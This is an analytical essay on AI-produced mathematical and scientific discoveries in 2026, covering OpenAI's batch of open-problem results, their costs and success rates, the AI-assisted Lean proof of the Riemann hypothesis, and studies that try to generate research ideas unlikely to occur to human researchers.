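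Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Some counterexamples take little insight to find, because a computer can try one whole number after another until a claim about all of them fails. The other results were general arguments, for which there is no such simple search. Finding a counterexample can also take a great deal of insight, as the unit-distance problem illustrates.

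About 156 of the results, or 42 per cent, came with a complete proof in Lean. Such a proof guarantees the logic, so a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the step towards the Riemann hypothesis, that means checking nine lines instead of a 199-page paper. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 372 results and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for advanced mathematics. Readers will probably find more mistakes, but even if a tenth of the results without a Lean proof were wrong, about 350 would survive and the success rate would fall only from 9.3 to 8.8 per cent.

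The count of 372 exaggerates the number of separate ideas, since one good method can solve many problems, for people as well as for AI. The proof about fractions relies on two other new results in the release, and four more of the papers cite the one on prime numbers. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that, he told Proofs and Prompts, "could not be farther apart".

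### What a result cost

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from giving one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the three hours cost $100 to $1,000.

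This is again the cost of a successful attempt. OpenAI didn't give the cost of a failed one, but if all 4,000 attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,100 to $11,000 per result and $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. At the top of that range, a full solution costs about as much as a junior mathematician earns in a few months, for a problem that mathematicians may have worked on for decades. These figures leave out the cost of developing the model, which is enormous but doesn't rise with the number of problems the model solves.

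OpenAI's statement suggests that the same internal model produced both the October results and the Navier–Stokes proof. If so, the model solved hundreds of problems with a few hours of one agent's time each, but needed a hundred years of agents' time for Navier–Stokes. The step towards the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from the standard three-hour procedure either, and probably took far more computing. So the prediction that the remaining problems would stay unsolved until a stronger model arrived is only partly right, because the same model can also solve harder problems with more computing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve could be solved that way.

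### Comparing success rates

Google had published similar figures in May for AlphaProof Nexus, a system that writes its proofs directly in Lean. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns.

| Test | Problems posed | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
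| Google, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI in October, any result | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI in October, full solution | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% |
| OpenAI in October, any result with a complete Lean proof | about 4,000 | about 156 | 3.9% |

The rows of the table are not directly comparable, because both the standards of success and the problems differed. Google's system got no credit for special cases or for an argument in ordinary English, so the last row is closest to its standard, though even that row includes some partial results. The problems differed even more. Erdős problems are mostly about combinatorics and whole numbers, and people using AI had probably already solved many of the easiest before Google's test. A conjecture about an integer sequence is often a pattern that somebody noticed in the first few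 terms, and perhaps nobody has ever tried to prove it. OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems from across mathematics. A company can get almost any success rate by choosing harder or easier problems. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9 per cent with the 45 per cent given in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

The human record on the Erdős list is harder still to compare. The 111 changes of status over 20 months average between five and six a month, while AI users solved about 50 problems in roughly four months, or about 12 a month. But the human figure includes rediscovered old solutions, and no one counted the mathematicians who tried a problem and gave up, so there is no human success rate per attempt. By definition, no one had solved any of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, however many people had tried.

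In the October release, the model solved a larger share of the most important problems than of the rest. Its solutions included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, so it solved at least 18 per cent of those OpenAI posed. Its other 282 results came from at least 3,500 less important problems, a rate of at most 8 per cent. If the same problems were hard for AI and for people, the model should have solved a smaller share of the important ones, since mathematicians had tried hardest to solve them. The ranking is only a rough guide to human effort, and famous problems may have clearer statements and more earlier work to build on. Even so, this is some of the best evidence from 2026 that the problems that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people.

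### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic released an AI-written proof of a statement called VP ≠ VNP. According to Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, computer scientists had regarded the question since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in their field. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

Suppose a firm has 20 workers and 20 jobs, and a table of ones and zeros records who can do which job. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give each worker a different job that they can do. There are 2.4 quintillion ways to match the workers with the jobs, so checking them one by one is impractical. A more efficient method takes about 20 million steps, but the number of steps roughly doubles with each extra worker. For 100 workers it takes more than 10³² steps, which no computer could finish.

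Another quantity, the determinant, is defined the same way except that half of the matchings count as negative. Those minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant of a table with 100 rows in fewer than a million steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked whether the permanent has a shortcut too. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members. If the permanent had a shortcut, everything in VNP would have one and the two classes would be the same. The proof shows that they are different, so the permanent has no shortcut.

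OpenAI released its own AI-written proof later the same day, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). In the spring, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all solved the same open problem from a set compiled by Epoch AI. Both cases suggest that much the same problems are easy for the leading models, which isn't surprising when their developers train them in similar ways on similar text. If so, a rival company's model adds few new discoveries.

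The timing also suggests that later models solved problems that earlier ones could not. One of OpenAI's ten results in August was about arithmetic circuits, and the central question of that subject, VP ≠ VNP, was settled less than four months later. The result on the full Riemann hypothesis came about six weeks after the partial one. In both cases the second system may have been stronger, its owner may have spent more on computing, or it may have built on the first result. The companies haven't published enough to distinguish between these explanations.

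### Twenty-five years in six months

Damon Binder, who researches AI risk at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, followed lists of the most important problems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which he posted on LessWrong as djbinder. Counting papers instead would give a minor lemma the same weight as a famous conjecture. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes his count for the top 300 problems. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 95 of them in 2026, and people working without AI resolved only seven of those.

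Binder extended the earlier human trend in a straight line and estimated that six months had produced roughly as much progress as 25 years of ordinary research. This is a fifty-fold speed-up, compared with the tenfold one that Dario Amodei had predicted for biology. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed human pace. It implies that people would have solved the other 88 problems at about 3.5 a year. People working without AI solved seven in 2026, and at that rate the 88 would have taken them 12 to 13 years, which would still be a speed-up of about 25 times.

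Neither figure describes a pace that can last, because the list is fixed. If another 88 problems were solved every six months, the remaining 205 of the 300 would run out in about 14 months. Either the pace will drop as the remaining problems prove harder, or stronger models will finish the list and mathematicians will have to write a new one. Six months of data is too little to tell whether this is the start of a lasting acceleration or the rapid clearing of a backlog.

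### How large the stock is

The weak form of the argument has passed its first test in one field, mathematics. The October figures give a lower bound on the stock of discoveries within easy reach. In the autumn of 2026, a single model could easily solve at least about 230 of the open problems that mathematicians had written down, and most took it a few hours each. Another 10,000 problems of the same sort would presumably yield another 600 solutions.

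AI made no progress on more than 90 per cent of the problems, however, all of which people had failed to solve. It did much better on problems that people had already solved. In late May, mathematicians tested AI on ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. Expert referees accepted seven of the AI proofs as they stood, asked for minor corrections to two and rejected one. The model that made little progress on the unsolved problems was newer and was tried months later, so what people find hard is evidently still hard for AI too, most of the time.

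The toy calculation with a million discoveries shows that these two rates are weak evidence about the kind of mind that produced them. An AI with the human profile but a reach half a standard deviation further could make all the discoveries that humans have made and about 4.5 per cent of the rest. An AI with the same reach and a correlation of 0.8 could make about 74 per cent of the human ones and 5 per cent of the rest. The tests of 2026 are too small, and their problems too carefully selected, to tell these cases apart. Finding out whether AI solved problems that people had nearly solved or ones that people could never have solved requires a closer look at the individual proofs.

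People chose the questions in all of these tests. An AI whose strengths differ from people's might find its easiest discoveries among theorems that no person has thought of asking about, and counting solutions to human problems would miss them. Some of the problems on the lists may also be false leads whose solutions matter to nobody. The 234 solutions are therefore a minimum for the number of easy discoveries, but they are little evidence of how many more there are or how much they are worth.

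## Were those results beyond human reach or only neglected?

A proof can show why nobody found it sooner, because it contains the missing ideas. If the proof is short and uses only methods that specialists in the field already know, people had probably neglected the problem. If it uses a published method from a distant field, the discovery was scattered across fields. Showing that a discovery was beyond human reach is much harder, because a problem's age can mislead. Even if a problem was posed in 1859, people have had only ten years to solve it if the last necessary idea appeared ten years ago.

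### Famous counterexamples

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers looked for a pattern in what language models had solved by early August. He argued that the models could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would already have produced a flood of results. Eight weeks later, OpenAI did release a large batch of 372 results. But its model made no progress on more than 90 per cent of the problems it attempted, so it is still worth asking which kinds of problem suit it.

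Gowers considered whether language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. He noted that they can also prove difficult statements, but almost all the most famous problems they had solved by then were solved with counterexamples. These included the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures and two of OpenAI's ten August results. One of those two results was the first example of a non-sofic group, an abstract system of symmetries that cannot be closely approximated by reshuffling a finite set of objects.

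The other concerned a puzzle about colours. Suppose a thread in one of k colours joins each pair of guests at a party. The largest party that can avoid a triangle of threads in a single colour has five guests when k is two and 16 when k is three. OpenAI's model showed that this limit grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the puzzle solved in his lifetime.

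Gowers warned that it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as a counterexample, because he thinks the label has to depend on which part of a statement takes the real effort to prove. In 1937 the Russian mathematician Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that there is no number beyond which the statement always holds, and any such number is a counterexample to that claim. But nobody would call the theorem a counterexample, because nearly all the work went into proving the statement for large odd numbers and hardly any into choosing the starting point.

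He also asked why language models would be good at counterexamples. One possible reason is that humans neglect them. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture usually try to prove it, and a doctoral student who spends four years looking for a counterexample to a true statement ends up with nothing. A model can try both to prove and to disprove a conjecture for a few hundred dollars. Neglect would explain the unit-distance result quite well, since most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. It does not explain the non-sofic group, because many group theorists suspected that one existed and had been looking for it.

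Later results also suggest that counterexamples are not the models' special strength. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the October release, and the two most famous results of November, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, are proofs. Gowers himself expected his analysis to become mainly a record of how things stood in August.

### Why so many Erdős problems fell

Erdős posed thousands of questions, far more than other mathematicians could work on seriously. Many take only a sentence or two to state and need little background, so an amateur can paste one into a chatbot. So most of the early AI solutions were probably neglected discoveries that a capable mathematician might have made with a free month.

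The unit-distance problem was different, because people had worked on it for 80 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, and within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved the result. People could understand and extend the connection once the model had made it, so the main obstacle had been making it, as one would expect of a scattered discovery.

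### One trick, two distant problems

Roman Sauer's reaction to the October release is a rare account of a scattered discovery by someone who had worked out one of its pieces. Sauer has a favourite trick for studying manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary flat space up close. He replaces the manifold with a looser object made of layers, using a construction from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun about curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work.

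Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that the trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he called "deeply creative". Anyone could have read the papers, but to find these solutions, a person had to know the trick, know both problems well and suspect that the trick applied to them. Sauer knew the trick better than anyone and had already been surprised by how often it worked in unexpected places, so people can make connections of this kind, but they do so slowly because each person knows only a few tricks and problems.

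Two solutions are too few to show how typical this is of the other 370 results. Someone could find out by counting the October papers that depend on methods from outside the problem's field.

Neglect is a poor explanation for many of the October results, because specialists had known about the problems for years and badly wanted the answers. Xiaolei Wu told Proofs and Prompts that the release settled almost all the major open problems in group theory. Wu had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT, and guessed that the attempts failed because the model was too old or had too little computing power. Henry Wilton counted at least 13 solved problems that he cared about a lot.

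The Navier–Stokes proof also depended on human ideas. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that OpenAI's system used. The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Many experts saw that result as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Since people had developed the method and at least one team, with AI's help, was close behind, the problem was probably within human reach, although people might have needed many more years to solve it.

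### Algorithms that people understood and improved

AI produced two results about algorithms, but people could understand them well enough to improve them. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. They had also assumed that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest route between every two of n places. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent saves about 1 per cent of the steps before counting any overhead, so it has no practical use.

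People had tried hard to find a faster method for shortest routes. Ryan Williams found one in 2014, but its saving was smaller than any fixed power of n. An internal Anthropic model found the proof that went further, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. They could hardly have done so without understanding the proof, so people could grasp the idea even though they had struggled to find it.

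The November result on minimum spanning trees looks more like one that humans had nearly reached. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, for example when a company lays cable between towns. Any method has to look at each possible link at least once, so the best possible method takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this with a method that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a method without randomness that was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it would stay below five for any network that could exist.

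Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song have closed this gap. Aaronson reported their paper in November and quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work of OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra.

In a sense, people may have had such an algorithm already. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. Their proof covers algorithms that use the links' costs only by comparing them. If the new algorithm is of that kind, theirs had the ideal speed all along, but nobody knew it.

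### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the strongest candidate for a discovery beyond human reach, because so many people had tried to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. If the hypothesis is true, a simple estimate of how many primes there are below a large number x can't be off by much more than the square root of x. For a trillion, it guarantees an error below about 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000.

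AI made quick progress on the problem. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that in August Claude could not prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. OpenAI's release on 6 October included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that limits the error to x raised to some fixed power below 1. Levent Alpöge and Claude found the first part of their argument that day, finished on 16 November, and announced the full proof four days later. They also proved a generalised version, which covers questions such as how many primes end in the digit 7.

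Their argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To prove an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system, he built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a zero repeated twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if the zero at each solution is repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

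Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because mathematicians detect them by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude got a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each extra link adds the same amount to the gain, but the loss grows with the square of the chain's length. Claude suggested a chain of about √x links, where the two balance, and this length gives the error its square-root size.

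Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him on what happened next: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Some of the mathematics was outside his expertise. The proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but not whether either could have done it alone.

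They released the proof as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how he recompiled all the files at the University of Waterloo and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran the files through an independently written checking program, and everything passed within a day.

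Alpöge did not release a version in ordinary language, saying it would be more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". He later admitted that he had inflated the length as a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), though some reports still give the original figure. The real document had about 60,000 pages, and he suspected most of them were unnecessary.

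### The human draft

A few hours after the announcement, the president of the American Mathematical Society, Vakil, released a draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) said that it was "so far looking good". The Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been checking it for months. The plan had been to spend another year polishing it and showing it to other experts, but Vakil decided it was better to release it immediately.

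| | Alpöge and Claude | Masullo |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Less than six weeks | 12 years |
| Length | About 17 million lines of Lean | 940 pages |
| Earlier work it builds on | Stepanov's argument | Alain Connes's trace formula |
| What it covers | The hypothesis and one generalisation | The hypothesis and a broader generalisation |
| Status in late November 2026 | Proved, with every step checked by computer | Not proved, and under major revision |

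The two approaches are very different. A known formula connects the primes with the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, the points where it equals zero. The hypothesis, in its original form, is that all the important zeros lie on a single line. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese account of the two proofs, explains that Connes strengthened the formula in 1998, but only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tried to extend this version to all primes. He then measured the functions involved so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the line could appear in his formula. By making the strip as narrow as he liked, he hoped to show that all the important zeros lie on the line.

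大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that people using AI found errors in the draft within eight hours, and that Masullo and Conrad had already known of some small gaps. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof. Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the hypothesis has one established proof and one human attempt that may or may not be repairable.

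If Masullo repairs the proof without borrowing from the AI's, the Riemann hypothesis was not beyond human reach. One person would have proved it in 12 years plus the time the repairs take, and AI would have produced the result perhaps only a year or two sooner. Two correct proofs from different starting points would also suggest that the hypothesis can be proved in several ways, which would have given people more chances to find a proof. If the draft can't be repaired, we learn little from it, because many earlier attempts also failed.

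That history is also weaker evidence than it looks. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the AI's proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of the mathematics it uses was therefore unavailable for most of the 167 years in which mathematicians failed. Alpöge also said he recognised a weaker form of Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's earlier results. If that gave him an essential clue, people working without AI had very little time to use it.

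Nuccio's remark suggests that the proof is a scattered discovery on an enormous scale. Many of its ingredients are published human results, which Rubinstein has listed. But no one person has mastered 50 years of number theory in all its branches, and a team would need to know which pieces to combine before it could divide up the work. A discovery can be so scattered that it is beyond human reach. The August 2025 comment depends on this assumption, that holding enough knowledge in one mind changes what that mind can think. The proof is the best evidence for it so far, but we don't know whether people could have found a simpler route.

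### Finding a proof and following it

People can follow many proofs they could never have found, so a discovery can be beyond their reach even if they would understand it immediately when shown it. The August 2025 comment includes the stronger prediction that some ideas will be nearly impossible for us to grasp.

Most of the AI results that experts have studied closely don't fit that prediction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had worked through that 199-page proof less than two weeks after its release. People had also improved the unit-distance and 3SUM results. But experts may have chosen the proofs that looked easiest to follow. Wilton thought checking and digesting the group theory alone would take months, and found that the papers varied wildly in quality.

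The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is much harder to follow, but that could be because its ideas are deep or because it is badly written. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a shorter version that proves the same theorems. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines and its compact edition about 76,000. The original was 57 times as long as the readable edition and more than 220 times as long as the compact one, so most of its length had nothing to do with the difficulty of the ideas.

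With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein has written a working draft of a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality. It doesn't prove the inequality, but reduces it to 13 simpler statements and explains which parts it takes from the Lean proof. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof. Two weeks is far too short to conclude that people can't understand it. At first, very few people could understand Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem either, but graduate students now study it.

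The next time an AI company has an unpublished proof of a well-known conjecture, it could measure how far the discovery is from human reach. It could pay a group of specialists to work on the problem for a year without AI and, if they failed, give them one hint at a time. The discovery was almost within their reach if they needed only the name of the right technique, and far beyond it if they still failed after seeing a full outline. Nobody has run this experiment on any of the 2026 results, and none of them is a confirmed case of a discovery beyond human reach. Several are plausible candidates, especially the Riemann hypothesis, and many more look scattered.

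### Is an unreadable proof a discovery?

Some people doubt that a proof nobody understands is a discovery. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. One reason is that a mathematician can, in principle, go through a proof alone and see that it is right, without taking anyone's word for the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs can provide certainty, though they don't consider them free from error. But they question whether certainty is all mathematicians want.

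The two proofs of November 2026 count against the first part of this argument. A leading expert spent months on a readable manuscript, and people using AI still found errors in it within hours of its release. Anyone with enough computing power can recheck the unreadable proof using scripts that Rubinstein has published. They have to trust the checking software, but several separately written programs agree. In this case, checking with Lean has protected people from mistakes better than human reading has.

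An unreadable proof can also be useful immediately. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those that need only the versions now proved have become theorems, without anyone having to understand why the hypothesis holds. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test that decides with certainty whether a number is prime, provided that the generalised hypothesis is true. That condition is now met, so the test is proven to work, though the practical benefit is negligible because programmers already use a randomised version that almost never makes a mistake.

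De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about understanding. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He also quotes Terence Tao, who thinks mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge would probably agree, since he expects others to simplify the argument massively and intends to write it up properly himself.

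*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), by the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman, goes further than Tao. It argues that mathematical results get their significance from the value people give them, so mathematicians are entitled to value proofs less now that machines can produce them easily. Braverman compares this to gold, which would lose its value within hours if someone invented alchemy. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians should reward, but it doesn't change how many discoveries are within AI's reach.

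The pace of later discoveries depends mostly on whether a proof contains ideas that can be used again. Stepanov, for example, proved a result that André Weil had already established in the 1940s, but he introduced a simpler method. Enrico Bombieri later extended that method to give a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis for all curves over finite fields.

An unreadable proof may contain equally valuable ideas. Claude did much of the work of adapting Stepanov's idea to the primes. Later models could search the 17 million lines for ideas to reuse, even if no person ever reads them.

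## Can models trained on human writing leave human lines of research?

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. A perfect predictor would continue each passage as its author did, so nothing in this training favours ideas that no author would have had. If models therefore share our blind spots, few of the discoveries that are hard for us will be easy for them, however much text they are trained on.

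Two things could still lead models trained on human writing away from human lines of research. A model learns from every community of researchers at once, so it could combine ideas that no single community holds. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, which don't have to resemble anything a person wrote.

### Breaking papers into ideas

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to measure which research ideas existing researchers are likely to have, and to find good ideas that they are unlikely to have. They collected 16,068 papers about language models, published between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarised each paper's methods and split the summaries into about 82,000 short statements. Software then grouped the statements that expressed the same idea, producing 273 "idea atoms". The average paper used 3.38 of them. One atom is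 the sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating the overlapping concepts inside a neural network. Another is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learnt that A is B fails to infer that B is A.

In this scheme, a research idea is a set of three atoms, and there are about 3.35 million possible sets. Two small models score each set. One of them, the coherence model, learnt which atoms tend to appear together in papers, so it gives a high score to a set that looks like the contents of a real paper.

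The availability model learnt from the publications of almost 40,000 authors. Its training task was to match a few of the atoms an author had used to the rest of that author's work. To score a new set, it finds the ten authors whose work fits the set best and takes the median of their ten scores. The median prevents one very prolific author from making an idea look available to a whole community. (The broadest author had used 145 of the 273 atoms.)

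The final ranking trades the two scores off:

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Unavailability is availability with its sign reversed, and both terms are measured in standard deviations from the average set. When β is 0, the ranking favours the sets most like existing papers, and when β is 1, it favours those least available to any group of authors, whether or not they make sense. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7 after a language model judged the originality and coherence of ideas at different settings. They kept the 300 highest-ranked sets, which they call "alien ideas", and had Claude write up sets as research proposals.

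### Models asked for new ideas

For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of atoms and asked 300 times, in separate conversations, for a combination that was both new and feasible. Claude included sparse autoencoders in 43 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 26 per cent. Claude's 300 answers contained only 190 different combinations. Allowing for partial overlaps, those answers had about as much variety as 56 completely different ideas, compared with 225 for the alien ideas and 250 for sets drawn at random.

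Claude and Gemini also repeated each other, much as rival companies' models have done in mathematics. They shared 20 complete combinations, whereas two random selections of the same size would almost never share one.

Much of the repetition came from asking the same question 300 times, because a model that can't see its earlier answers will keep giving its most likely one. When Claude had to list all 300 combinations in a single answer, their variety rose from 56 to 198. The models could therefore produce less obvious ideas, but their first answer was usually a fashionable one.

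The same habit reappeared when AI did the research. A system built on Claude ran small experiments on ten ideas from each source and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas used sparse autoencoders or similar tools for looking inside a model, but eight of the ten reports on those ideas did. None of the reports on the alien ideas did. An unusual starting point may therefore be enough to keep an AI researcher away from familiar topics, but someone or something has to supply it.

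### Predicting the papers of 2025

To test their scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the whole system using only papers from before 2025. This gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. They kept the 10,000 highest-ranked sets, less than 1 per cent of the total. They then counted how many of the 2,424 sets in 2025 papers were among those 10,000. A set was strictly new if no earlier paper in the collection had used its three atoms together.

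| Weight on unavailability (β) | All 2025 sets found | Times chance | Strictly new sets found | Times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 | 29 | 2.35 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 | 40 | 3.24 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 | 16 | 1.3 |

The 35.9 mostly reflects sets that earlier papers had already used (733 of the 762), so the coherence model was mainly predicting that researchers would go on combining the same things. Strictly new sets are a better test. We would expect about 12 of them by chance, while ranking by coherence finds 29, and adding some weight on unavailability raises this to 40. The scores do contain some information about new ideas, but they produce only 40 successes in a list of 10,000.

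At 0.7, the setting that produced the alien ideas, the list contained only ten of the 2025 sets, about half as many as expected by chance. Artiles and colleagues suggest that researchers may need more than a year to reach such unusual combinations. That may be true, but a list of bad ideas would contain just as few of the sets.

Any test of this kind counts an idea as a success only if people publish it later, so it can confirm neglected and scattered discoveries that people were about to make, but never a discovery beyond their reach. Such a test would give a score close to zero to a method that became very good at finding ideas no human would have.

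The availability score is also a rough measure. Artiles and colleagues tested it on researchers whose work was not used in its training. If the score were used to pick which of two real papers a researcher had written, it would be right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Whether the alien ideas are any good

Ten people with postgraduate degrees in computer science or machine learning each rated four proposals, one from each source, without knowing where they came from. The alien ideas and Claude's both averaged 4.03 out of 5, random sets 3.75 and Gemini's 3.68. With only ten proposals from each source, these differences could easily be luck. Random sets also scored slightly higher than Gemini's deliberate choices, which is suspicious. The write-ups may be the reason, since Claude wrote all of them and a fluent writer can make almost any three ideas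 sound as if they belong together.

Two of the ten experiments on random sets failed completely, and another language model that compared the finished reports ranked those on random sets well below the rest. Reports on alien ideas ranked highest on average, slightly ahead of those on Claude's ideas. So the method found ideas more varied than Claude's and probably about as good. Two of the researchers co-founded Tiptree Systems, a company that develops tools for finding research ideas, so an independent replication would be useful.

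The method can only recombine what is already in the literature, so it could not have proposed the sparse autoencoder before somebody invented it. It also can't distinguish ideas that nobody has thought of from ideas that researchers avoid because they are dangerous, which would matter in a field such as virology.

In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that people can understand this sort of alien idea once someone states it. They ask whether language models also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They argue mathematically that such distinctions could exist, because there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. This doesn't show that any model uses one, which they leave to future experiments.

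### Materials that nobody had tested

Artiles and colleagues took the idea of availability from *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023), a study of materials and medicines. Sourati and Evans modelled a reader wandering through the literature. The reader starts with a useful property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, and picks a random paper that mentions it. From that paper the reader moves to one of its authors or materials, then to another paper involving that author or material, and so on. Scientists working on the property are likely to think of the materials that the reader reaches often.

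Sourati and Evans predicted human discoveries well with a method that takes account of who wrote each paper. Using only papers published before 2001, they listed 50 materials for each of three electrical properties. Their lists were on average about twice as accurate as those from an earlier method that analysed only the text of papers. In 2020 they used their method to list possible drugs for Covid-19, and more than a third of these entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the text-based method.

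They then reversed the method so that it avoided ideas people would think of. They set a parameter between −1, which favored the ideas most accessible to scientists, and 1, which favored the least accessible. At 0, the method used only scientific plausibility. They estimated this from how closely the literature's language linked a material to a property. As they raised the parameter, people later discovered fewer of the suggested ideas and usually took longer to discover the ones they did.

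Sourati and Evans also found a way to judge suggestions that nobody had followed up. For materials that turn heat into electricity, they used quantum mechanics to calculate an important part of the performance. For drugs, they measured how close the drug and the disease were in a network of interacting proteins. They could calculate these scores for about 45 per cent of the properties and diseases. As the dial passed 0, the share of suggestions that people went on to discover fell sharply, but the scores generally did not fall much until about 0.4. The best range was usually between 0.2 and 0.3, where the average score was often higher than for published discoveries.

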